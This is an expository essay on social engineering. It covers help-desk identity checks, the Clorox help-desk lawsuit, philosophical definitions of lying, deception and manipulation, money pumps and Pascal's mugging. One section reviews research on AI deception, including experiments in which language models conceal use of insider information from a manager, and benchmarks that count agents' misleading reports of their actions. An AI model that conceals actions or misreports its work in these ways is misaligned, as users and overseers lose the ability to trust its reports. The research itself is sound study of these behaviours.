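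A lost-phone exception can also do lasting damage. Once the clerk has registered a new number for the accountant, every later code goes to the outsider, who can then pass the strong check. Rogers and colleagues point out that attackers can also get a code without the help desk, by tricking the account's owner into reading it to them.

### What a correct answer is worth

This example uses invented figures to show how much a clerk can learn from a security question. Suppose one caller in 200 is an impostor, real employees answer the question correctly 95% of the time (some forget), and impostors answer correctly 5% of the time. The table shows the results for 40,000 calls, first with these figures and then after a data leak that lets 90% of impostors answer correctly.

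| | Real employees | Impostors | Impostors as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| All callers | 39,800 | 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Callers who pass, before the leak | 37,810 | 10 | About 1 in 3,800 |
| Callers who pass, after the leak | 37,810 | 180 | About 1 in 211 |

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result in one step. The odds that a caller is an impostor start at 1 to 199. Before the leak, an impostor is 5/95 times as likely as an employee to pass, so a correct answer lowers the odds to 1 to 3,781. After the leak, the ratio is 90/95, so a correct answer lowers the odds only to about 1 to 210, and the clerk learns little from it.

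The callers who fail matter just as much, because they are the ones who ask for an exception. Before the leak, 1,990 real employees and 190 impostors give a wrong answer, so about ten in every eleven people who fail are genuine. A clerk who has dealt with many such callers has good reason to think the next one is a real employee. But if the clerk excuses everyone who fails and has a plausible story, all 200 impostors get through, and the share of impostors among successful callers goes back to 1 in 200. The question then no longer helps to keep impostors out, even though each exception was probably right on its own.

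A second question helps only if the attacker can't answer that one too. Someone with a copy of the accountant's personnel file can give both her employee number and her manager's name. Calling back on the number on file, one of the procedures that Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues list, is a better test because it depends on having the phone instead of knowing a fact. An attacker may therefore claim that the phone is lost, which gives a reason to skip the call.

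The example understates the risk in two ways. Attackers choose which accounts to target, so a call about the finance director's password is more likely to come from an impostor than the average of 1 in 200 suggests. They can also try again. If an impostor has a 5% chance of success on each call and the calls are independent, twenty calls give a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

### Source, pretext and demand

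In the arithmetic, the clerk only asks a question and marks the answer. In a real call the clerk also decides when to stop asking, and Rogers and colleagues model that decision. They divide a fraudulent approach into three components. The source is the attacker, who has a certain credibility. The pretext is the informational setting of the conversation. The third component is the set of demands and the argument for meeting them.

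The model draws on a psychological theory in which people judge a message in two ways, often at the same time. Heuristic processing is quick and relies on cues, such as whether the speaker sounds like a colleague. Systematic processing is slow and examines what the speaker claims. People stop examining once they reach the sufficiency threshold, the point at which they feel they know enough. The gap between what they think they know and that threshold is their information insufficiency, and a larger gap makes them ask more questions.

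A successful pretext closes the gap between how much the clerk seems to know and how much the clerk feels a need to know. Rogers and colleagues propose that it does so by raising what the clerk seems to know already, whereas earlier researchers had suggested that it lowers the threshold for knowing enough. An outsider who mentions the accountant's department, her manager and the software update that everyone is complaining about gives the clerk a good deal of information, and further questions start to feel unnecessary. These details may all be true. The attacker needs enough true details for the clerk to recognise, and any invented ones must fit with them, because an inconsistency would start the clerk thinking.

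The two explanations point to different remedies. If pretexts lower the threshold, a company can set it by rule, requiring clerks to complete the same steps however the call feels. If pretexts inflate the clerk's sense of knowing the caller, training should also teach clerks how easily a stranger can find out the details that make a caller seem familiar. Rogers and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, so a sensible company would do both. Under either explanation, time pressure helps the attacker because it leaves the clerk less time to examine the request carefully.

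According to Rogers and colleagues, the source, the demand and the pretext are all fake. The working definition of social engineering requires only one of them to be fake. For example, when the real accountant invents the director's approval, only the pretext is false.

### Why people accept the story

Explanations of why people comply usually start with the psychologist Robert Cialdini's *Influence* (1984), which sets out six principles. People tend to return favours, stay consistent with what they have already said or done, follow what others are doing, obey authority, agree with people they like, and want what is scarce. Cialdini later added a seventh, unity, meaning a sense of shared identity. A caller who thanks the clerk for helping last week, mentions the finance director and claims to have a meeting in ten minutes is using several of these principles at once.

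Frank Stajano, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson, an expert on confidence tricks, drew their principles from scams instead. Wilson had helped recreate these scams on unsuspecting members of the public for the BBC television series *The Real Hustle*. Stajano and Wilson's *Understanding Scam Victims* (2011) also has seven principles. Three resemble Cialdini's: people comply with authority, feel safer when others seem to be taking the same risk, and decide differently under time pressure. The other four are distraction, kindness, need and greed, and the victim's own dishonesty.

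Two of these additions, kindness and dishonesty, fit the help desk particularly well. Companies hire help-desk staff to be helpful, so kindness explains why a good clerk may be easier to fool than a rude one. The dishonesty principle covers people drawn into something illicit who then cannot complain to the police. In a milder version, a clerk who bent a rule as a favour and later has doubts cannot report the call without admitting the favour.

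These principles explain why a clerk accepts a story, but using them does not make a call social engineering. Cialdini gathered much of his material by training alongside salespeople and fundraisers, whose work is mostly lawful and often honest. An impostor can also get a password by deception while using hardly any of the principles, for example by reciting the right employee number in a bored voice.

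A company also cannot reliably predict who will be fooled. The studies that Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed suggest that more persuasive messages succeed more often, but their findings on personality are inconsistent. One study linked extroversion to falling for more phishing, and another linked it to falling for less. The review also cites a study in which training reduced the share of people who fell for an attack from 62.5% to 37%. Training helped, but more than a third of people were still fooled, so a company cannot rely on alert staff alone.

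### The Clorox calls

Clorox, the American cleaning products company, has described a much simpler approach. In July 2025 it filed suit in a California state court against Cognizant, the contractor that had run its IT help desk for about a decade. The account of the calls comes from Clorox's complaint, which quotes parts of the recordings but gives only one side of the dispute.

Clorox says it had given the help desk a clear procedure. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), agents were to send anyone who needed a new password to MyID, a tool that let employees verify their identity and reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the caller's MyID username and manager's name. After the reset, the agent had to email both the employee and the manager.

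The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports Clorox's account of a call on 11 August 2023. The caller asked for a new password for an employee's account with Okta, a service that handles logins. The help-desk agent asked the caller to connect to the company's private network first. "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," the caller said in one of the recordings, and the agent offered to provide one, then reset both passwords. The caller then said that their multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that a login requires, was not working, and the agent reset that too.

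The caller phoned twice more that day about the same employee. The help desk reset the second proof and the Okta login again, and changed the phone number that received the employee's security codes. Clorox alleges that the help desk never asked for the manager's name or the username and never sent the emails. The intruder used the first account to gather information about the company, then used the same method to get into the account of an employee in IT security, which had privileged access to the network.

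Clorox says it detected the intrusion within three hours, but it still had to take systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It claims about $380 million in losses and also wants punitive damages. SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack* breaks the figure down into $49 million for repairing the damage and hundreds of millions in lost business. Reports at the time linked the attack to the criminal group Scattered Spider, though SecurityWeek noted that the link was unconfirmed.

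Cognizant denies responsibility. In CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, Cognizant spokesman Jeff DeMarrais said that Clorox had hired the company for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that Cognizant had reasonably performed them, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. He called Clorox's own security system inept. The reply CRN printed does not address the recordings.

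The complaint about Clorox's system has some merit, even if the agents did everything Clorox alleges. The fallback check consisted of a manager's name and a username, both of which a prepared attacker might find or guess. Had the agents followed the procedure, they would have stopped a caller who knew nothing, but perhaps not one who had done some research. The email to the manager might have been more useful, since it would have alerted someone the caller was not impersonating.

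Clorox originally sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. The last claim presumably concerned Cognizant's assurances that its staff were following the rules. CSO Online's *Clorox sues Cognizant for $380M over alleged helpdesk failures in cyberattack* reports that a Cognizant team leader confirmed the training in February 2023 with the words "Educated the team". Clorox's lawyers called such assurances a lie. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but allowed most of the suit to continue, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the remaining claims are true.

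### Whether a bare claim of identity is enough

Specialists disagreed about whether the Clorox calls were social engineering. Maxie Reynolds, a security expert not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgement would need the full transcripts. But if the callers only had to ask, she said, "that's not social engineering", and the agents had failed in their duty (*Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, Insurance Journal, 2025). Prabhjyot Kaur, an analyst at Everest Group, called a plain request for a reset the "lowest-effort social engineering" in remarks published by CSO Online, and said attackers try it before anything more elaborate.

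The callers do seem to have communicated something false. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* reports that the caller claimed to be a Clorox employee, and TechInformed describes a hacker impersonating one. Even the quoted sentence about having no password was misleading. It was literally true, but saying it to a help desk that serves employees implied that the caller was an employee who ought to have one.

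It is harder to tell whether the agents' decisions depended on the false claim. An agent who asks no questions may believe that callers are who they appear to be, or may hand out passwords without caring who is calling, and the recordings would sound much the same either way. If the agent believes the caller, the decision depends completely on the false claim, since the agent has nothing else to rely on, and the call is social engineering under the working definition. If the agent doesn't care who is calling, the claim makes no difference, and Reynolds's description fits better.

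It seems more likely that the agent believed the caller's story. The agent apparently treated the caller as the account's owner throughout, first asking them to connect to the network and then offering a password so that they could. The published excerpts contain no evidence that the agent would have offered somebody else's password to a stranger who claimed no connection to the company. Recordings of other calls could settle this, particularly calls in which someone openly asked about a colleague's account.

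A bare false claim of identity can be enough if the gatekeeper believes it and acts on it. The definition does not require the lie to be clever or the gatekeeper to be careful. Reynolds's charge of negligence may still be correct, because an agent can be both deceived and negligent, like a shopkeeper who accepts an obviously forged banknote. Clorox has a legal interest in making the calls sound simple, because a simpler lie strengthens its case that Cognizant was grossly negligent. Its lawyers' statement that no "elaborate ploy" duped Cognizant does not rule out that a very simple ploy did.

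## How social engineering differs from lying, deception, manipulation and coercion

The Clorox caller who said "I don't have a password" may have been telling the literal truth, but the sentence helped mislead the agent. In everyday speech, people might use "lie", "deception" and "manipulation" interchangeably to describe it. Philosophers use these words more carefully, and social engineering overlaps with all three but is not the same as any of them.

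### Lying and deception

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of lying. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) starts from the traditional one, which is that to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true.

Lying depends on what the speaker believes, so a lie can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the guards find the comrade there. Similarly, suppose the accountant tells the help desk clerk that the finance director has approved her access to the payroll files. She thinks she is making this up, but the director did approve it that morning. She has lied to the clerk, but she has not socially engineered him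 under the working definition, because the fact he relied on is true and she is entitled to the access.

A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, and some philosophers hold that a liar need not want to be believed. In an example from Thomas Carson, a student who cheated in an exam tells the dean that he did not. The student knows the dean won't believe him, but he also knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. The denial works without fooling anyone because it exploits the dean's policy, which is different from giving him false information.

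On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success, so if the person doesn't form the false belief, you have only attempted to deceive them. The working definition of social engineering also requires success, so a refused request counts as attempted social engineering.

A person can deceive without making a statement. A man who wears a police uniform without being an officer deceives anyone who takes him for one, but on the usual view he has not lied, because he has not said anything. A person can also deceive by saying something true. Mahon gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a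 date with him the night before. Philosophers call this kind of misleading truth a palter.

Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would allow that she deceived him. Many others reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and say she only misled him. Philosophers also disagree about whether the deceiver must believe the claim is false. Suppose a caller tells a clerk that the director has approved a request, but has no belief about whether this is true. Carson would still count this as deception if the claim is false and the clerk believes it, and it would be odd to excuse the caller because they hadn't checked.

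Chisholm and Feehan also count letting someone keep a false belief as deception, which makes some help-desk cases harder to classify. If a clerk answers the phone with "Is that Anna again?" and an outsider carries on with the request, the outsider is acting as Anna and has communicated something false. If a receptionist mistakes a silent visitor for a contractor and hands him a pass, the visitor may deceive by omission when he takes it, but he did nothing to create the mistake. The working definition does not cover him until he starts acting as a contractor.

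### Three accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion and coercion, but not all influence between the two is manipulative. In his March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups.

Some theorists hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and an exaggerated idea of subliminal advertising. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more plausible version, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But some manipulation is completely open. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, for example, doesn't hide the nagging or its purpose.

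Another group treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets the target to adopt a false belief, an unjustified emotion or a bad reason. Iago does this to Othello, as does someone who makes a friend feel guilty over nothing. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this as the most influential account but argues that it fails. Emotional blackmail is a strong counterexample. If Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she does what he wants, and he means it, she has understood her situation correctly.

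The remaining group sees manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with her. This view covers nagging and emotional blackmail well, but it leaves out Iago, who drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious and puts no pressure on him. Most writers who discuss pressure avoid this problem by claiming only that some manipulation involves it.

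One response is to accept both kinds, as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both kinds lead the target into a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against the target's own better judgement. The same year Shlomo Cohen argued that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover every case of manipulation.

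If a security standard defines social engineering as "manipulating people", nagging a clerk for a password counts as social engineering under some theories of manipulation but not others.

### Coercion and bribery

Coercion leaves a person's reasoning intact. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses the philosopher Allen Wood's definition, under which coercion reduces the target's acceptable choices to one. A clerk who resets a password because a blackmailer holds compromising photographs may be choosing sensibly between bad options.

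Coercion can also involve deception. Mahon's entry mentions a householder who hears a noise at night and shouts that he is bringing his rifle down, although he doesn't have one. If there are burglars and they run, they have given in to a threat that was also a lie.

A bribe differs from a threat because it adds an attractive option without making the existing ones worse. If the briber pays a clerk as promised, the clerk has no false belief about the deal. The bribe may still be manipulation on Rudinow's definition, for instance if the briber chose the clerk because his gambling debts would make the money hard to refuse.

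The table compares some simple cases. The last column applies the working definition.

| Case | Lie | Deception | Pressure or payment | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone avoids a party by telling a friend they are ill | Yes | Yes, if the friend believes it | No | No, since no rule protects anything here |
| A poker player raises on a weak hand and the opponent folds | No | Yes | No | No, since the rules entitle the bluffer to the pot |
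| A stranger in a borrowed fire inspector's uniform gets into a server room without speaking | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An outsider truthfully says he has been locked out of the accountant's account all morning, and the clerk takes him for the accountant | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An employee truthfully says she will lose her job unless the clerk opens a file she is not allowed to see | No | No | Guilt | No |
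| A visitor sincerely praises a guard until he waves the visitor through without a pass | No | No | Flattery | No |
| A blackmailer threatens to publish real photographs | No | No | Threat | No |
| A blackmailer threatens to publish photographs that do not exist | Yes | Yes | Threat | Fits the wording, but "a false threat" is clearer |
| A stranger pays a clerk for a password reset | No | No | Payment | No |

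The man told the truth when he said he was locked out, since the account was not his. But like the Clorox caller, he got the clerk to rely on a false implication, in his case that the account belonged to him.

### Whether social engineering requires deception

Those who favour a broad definition can argue that the damage is the same whichever method is used. The accountant's mailbox is equally open to an outsider whether the clerk believed a story, feared a threat or took a bribe. They can also argue that the methods mix. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan has described manipulation as combining elements of coercion and deception. A caller who poses as the finance director and shouts at the clerk fits her description, because the clerk reasonably fears the director's anger but wrongly believes the caller is the director.

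Those who favour a narrow definition can reply that a bribed clerk knows the rule is being broken, which is why better identity checks stop impostors but not bribes. A fooled clerk will also probably report the call once he learns the truth, while a bribed clerk will try to hide it. A threatened clerk may want to report it but be too frightened, so a company also needs a confidential way for staff to ask for help.

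This reply needs a correction, because a fooled gatekeeper sometimes knows that a rule is being broken. A clerk who skips a step for a caller with a child in hospital knows about the step. The clerk's mistake is about the child. It is more useful to ask whether the truth would have stopped the clerk. Learning that there was no sick child probably would have. A bribed clerk already knows that the stranger doesn't own the account, so better information changes nothing. With a blackmailer, it depends on whether the photographs exist. (This question helps to choose a remedy. It does not replace the counterfactual test.)

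The narrow definition also excludes fewer cases than it seems to. A stranger on the phone has few honest ways to pressure a clerk. The clerk has no reason to fear a stranger's displeasure, so the caller has to pretend to be someone whose displeasure matters. The shouting "director" is therefore a social engineer on either definition, because the pressure depends on a false identity.

The narrow definition excludes bribes, real threats, and pressure from people who really have power over the target. Suppose the real finance director bullies a clerk into giving him access he is not allowed to have. This involves no deception, so staff trained only to spot impostors would be unprepared for it. Such training would also teach them to give in to angry directors, which is what an impostor needs them to do. Under a broad definition, the training would automatically cover this case.

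Under the broad definition, a reader who learns that an attacker "socially engineered" a clerk can't tell whether the clerk was a victim or an accomplice. The narrow definition avoids this ambiguity, as long as the description of the incident also mentions any threat or payment.

Even on the narrow definition, the person who grants the request need not be the one who was fooled. In another of Rudinow's examples, a man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in on these grounds. Similarly, a payments clerk may doubt an invoice but have to pay it because a fooled manager approved it. The manager is the gatekeeper whom the fraudster socially engineered, and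 stricter checks by the clerk would not have stopped the payment, because the clerk had no power to refuse it.

### Definitions written for AI systems

The philosophical definitions mostly refer to beliefs and intentions, and it is unclear whether AI systems have either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether the most advanced models have the mental states needed to lie and deceive. Researchers who want to measure deception before this is settled have either defined belief and intention in terms of behaviour or dropped intention from their definitions.

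The best-known behavioural definition of deception comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain it with a small game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. A second player sees that choice, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The second player wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

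In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the second player attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending, because it isn't attacked. If it retreated, it would get 1 point for the action that suits it, but it would be attacked and miss out on those 2 points. After a defence, the second player does better by not attacking, since nine in ten signallers are strong.

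The definition then works in three steps:

- A player believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. The second player holds back, as it would against a signaller it knew to be strong, and would have attacked one it knew to be weak. So when the signaller is weak, the second player falsely believes it is strong.
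- A player intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the second player were certain to hold back anyway, a weak signaller would do better to retreat, for 3 points instead of 2. So it defends in order to prevent the attack.
- The signaller deceives the second player if it intentionally causes the second player's decision, the second player has a false belief, and the signaller does not share that belief. All three conditions hold when the signaller is weak.

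*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls this notion of intent "behavioral rather than mentalistic". It can give odd results. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by this test it doesn't believe that it is weak either, even though it has observed that it is. But the test of intent is useful because anyone who can rerun a system under changed conditions can apply it. Suppose an AI agent tells a help desk that it is the accountant. If it would drop the claim once the reset was guaranteed, it was making the claim to get the reset. The counterfactual test for social engineering is instead to remove the falsehood and see what the gatekeeper does.

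Other definitions of deception do not require intent. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) covers both intentional and unintentional deception with a measure called belief misalignment, which matched human judgements of deception more closely than four earlier measures.

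*AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, counts statements to the user that materially mislead about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome. It judges these statements against a record of what the agent did and makes no claim about what the agent intended. It excludes honest uncertainty, disclosed failures and reliance on a faulty tool that the agent had no reason to distrust, which removes many innocent mistakes. This kind of definition suits someone who needs to know whether an agent's reports are reliable, since a user who acts on a false report suffers the same loss whatever made the report false.

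### Intent when nobody knows whether a system has any

Some researchers keep intent in the definition of deception because they want to predict what a system will do next. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology and requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. The original psychological definition includes unsuccessful attempts, so it treats "deception" more like the way philosophers treat "lying".

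Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a twig. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently against someone who could not be fooled. Smith and colleagues call this last kind tactical deception and consider it the most dangerous in AI systems, since a system capable of it might also undermine the tests meant to detect it.

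It takes experiments to tell whether misleading behaviour is deliberate. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden, may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more plausible. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by changing what its listener knows. But they also have to establish what the model believes, and Smith and colleagues found that a prompt meant to make a model lie can seem to change its beliefs instead. A model told to play a deceptive character may also simply be following instructions in a story.

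*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show why output alone is not enough to establish deception. A machine flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it makes the trade and hides it, but nothing in the machine is directed at influencing what anyone believes.

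Shkolnikov then ran experiments on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had used a confidential tip about a merger and now had to answer a manager's question about it. In some runs the manager already knew about the tip. When she did not, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. So the models responded to whether there was anyone to mislead, but the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. In Gemma it was 59 points when the question was framed positively and 8 when it was framed negatively.

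Another experiment tested where the strategy came from. Giving the models a motive to hide the tip had much less effect than telling them how to hide it, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov compares a model that has been told how to hide the tip to a person reading out a misleading script that someone else wrote. The listener is deceived, but the script is not evidence that the person reading it thought of deceiving anyone.

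Definitions of AI manipulation face the same problem. Carroll and colleagues describe it along four dimensions: whether training rewarded the system for influencing people, whether it intended to, whether the influence was covert, and whether it did harm. By intent they mean only that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They say there is no agreed method for measuring intent, but that a definition without intent would include a system that manipulated someone once by accident while trying random actions.

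Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree has been coerced. The nagged parent is a counterexample, since giving in to a teenager is hardly coercion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. Under that definition, a chatbot that openly begged a user not to log off would not be manipulating them.

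*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and treats deception as a special case of it. The paper separates the harm in the process from any harm in the outcome. In its studies of 10,101 people, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind, so attempts and successes need to be counted separately. Researchers have not settled on any of these approaches, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

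*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests avoiding the question of a system's own intent by inferring intent from the designers, the purpose of the product, the user or the foreseeable effects. Noggle describes a similar option, on which a system manipulates people if its designer took too little care to prevent it. These approaches help to decide who is responsible. They are less helpful for explaining a particular call to a help desk, because the designer's level of care doesn't determine whether the agent tells the clerk something false.

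The working definition of social engineering also needs some notion of purpose, since it excludes the accountant who honestly but wrongly believes the director has approved her access. For an AI agent, investigators can replace the question of honesty with an experiment. Suppose an agent falsely tells a clerk that the director has approved a request. Investigators can run the agent many times, sometimes with a clerk who requires approval and sometimes with one who doesn't. If it claims approval mainly when the clerk requires it, the claim is probably a means of getting the request granted. If it claims approval equally often either way, it has more likely misread its records or made the approval up for no purpose. The experiment doesn't show whether a person told the agent to lie, so investigators have to check its instructions for that.

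## Manipulation by paradox and contradiction

Paradox-based manipulation exploits a contradiction or flaw in the target's own rules, preferences or reasoning, and doesn't require the target to believe anything false. Thomas Carson's cheating student exploited the dean's policy by lying, but people can also exploit someone's rules while saying only true things.

### The money pump

Suppose Maria owns A. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and one dollar, and she agrees. She then accepts his offer of B for C and another dollar, and finally A for B and a third dollar. She now has A again, is $3 poorer, and would agree to the same trades again. The trader told her nothing false, and she got exactly what he promised at each step.

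Such preferences can have ordinary reasons. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on the theory of rational choice, gives the example of someone who takes sugar in coffee. They can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in each of those pairs they prefer less sugar for their health. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three because they have a sweet tooth.

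Philosophers mostly use the money pump to argue that circular preferences are irrational. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and describes the victim as someone the trader may have "manipulated" into paying. The word seems right, but neither the trickery account nor the pressure account of manipulation covers Maria's case, because she has no false belief and nobody is pressing her.

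One might reply that the trader did hide his plan to make two more offers. If Maria had known about them, she could have reasoned backwards. Once she held B, she would pay to get A back, so swapping C for B would mean paying twice more to end up with A. She prefers C to that, so she would have stopped after the first trade. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this reply, because an exploiter who wins by knowing more than the victim has not shown that the victim is irrational.

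The book therefore describes a version in which the victim knows everything in advance. The trader asks Maria for a dollar to let her keep A and end the matter. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, free of charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer her C for A, also free, and then leave. Maria again starts from the end:

- At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A.
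- Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B.
- Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B. She would rather have A and be a dollar poorer, so she pays.

She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. More information would not help her, since she already has all of it and has used it without error. A consistent set of preferences would help, and a firm resolution to refuse everything might too, though the book argues against resolutions as a solution.

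### Pascal's mugging

A second puzzle, Pascal's mugging, does involve a false story, which makes it harder to classify. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, it first appeared in a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned it into a dialogue about a promise.

Bostrom's mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal instead. Pascal chooses whatever has the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up. He measures value in happy days, and he thinks that twice as many days are always twice as good. The mugger claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that the mugger would also keep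 any promise he made at one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸, in return for it. The expected value of accepting is then

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days,

which is far more than the one day Pascal gives up. He can find no mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

If p is the probability that the mugger delivers, V the size of the promise and w the value of the wallet, Pascal pays whenever p × V is greater than w. With a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and a promise of 10²⁰ days, the expected value is 100,000 days. The mugger can always choose a V large enough to make p × V greater than w, however small Pascal makes p.

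The mugger's story is presumably invented, and Pascal would have kept his wallet without it, so the counterfactual test doesn't rule out social engineering. But the working definition also requires the target to accept the false fact, and Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying and tells him so. He pays because of how he treats tiny probabilities.

Asking for proof of identity would not protect Pascal, because the mugger could offset his doubts by promising more. Suppose the result made Pascal a thousand times more doubtful, lowering his estimate to 10⁻¹⁹. The mugger could raise the promise to 10²¹ days, and the expected value would again be 100. A help-desk clerk who became a thousand times more doubtful about a caller would end the call.

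### Replies to the mugger

One reply is that value has an upper limit. If no outcome could be worth more to Pascal than a million happy days, a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ would make the promise worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. But the limit has to be low enough, since in Bostrom's example any limit above 10¹⁶ days still leaves Pascal open to the mugging. And if the limit is low, a person whose life was already close to it would see almost no reason to want more of anything, however good. Bostrom blocks this reply by having Pascal say that his scale of value is unbounded.

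Another reply is that bigger promises are less credible. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way at first, giving the mugger one chance in a thousand of bringing back 100 livres but a much lower chance of bringing back 20,000, since the man probably doesn't have that much money. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, made the same argument and pointed out that the mugger never objects to it. On this view, Pascal errs later, when the mugger asks how likely he is to keep *any* promise, however extravagant, and Pascal answers with a single number.

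This reply works only if the probability falls fast enough as the promise grows. Suppose Pascal gives a promise of 10¹⁵ days a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so its expected value is 0.1 days. If the probability falls tenfold each time the promise grows tenfold, the expected value stays at 0.1 days and Pascal can ignore the offer. If the probability only halves each time, the expected value rises to 0.5 days and then to 2.5, and the mugger gets the wallet after raising his offer twice.

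The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability should fall that fast in Yudkowsky's version, which is about other people's lives. If a huge number of people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should doubt it in proportion to the number of people affected. The Wikipedia entry *Pascal's mugging* calls this a "leverage penalty" and reports Yudkowsky's criticism that it could lead people to dismiss such a situation even when they have good enough evidence to take it seriously. Hanson's argument applies less easily to Bostrom's version, where all the happy days go to Pascal himself.

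Pascal could also consider other remote possibilities, such as a different stranger rewarding him enormously tomorrow for having kept his wallet. If that is about as likely as the mugger's story, the two cancel out. This is a version of an old objection to Pascal's wager, that a person betting on God has many possible gods to choose from. The reply depends on the possibilities being evenly balanced, and the mugger can argue that they aren't, because he has actually made an offer.

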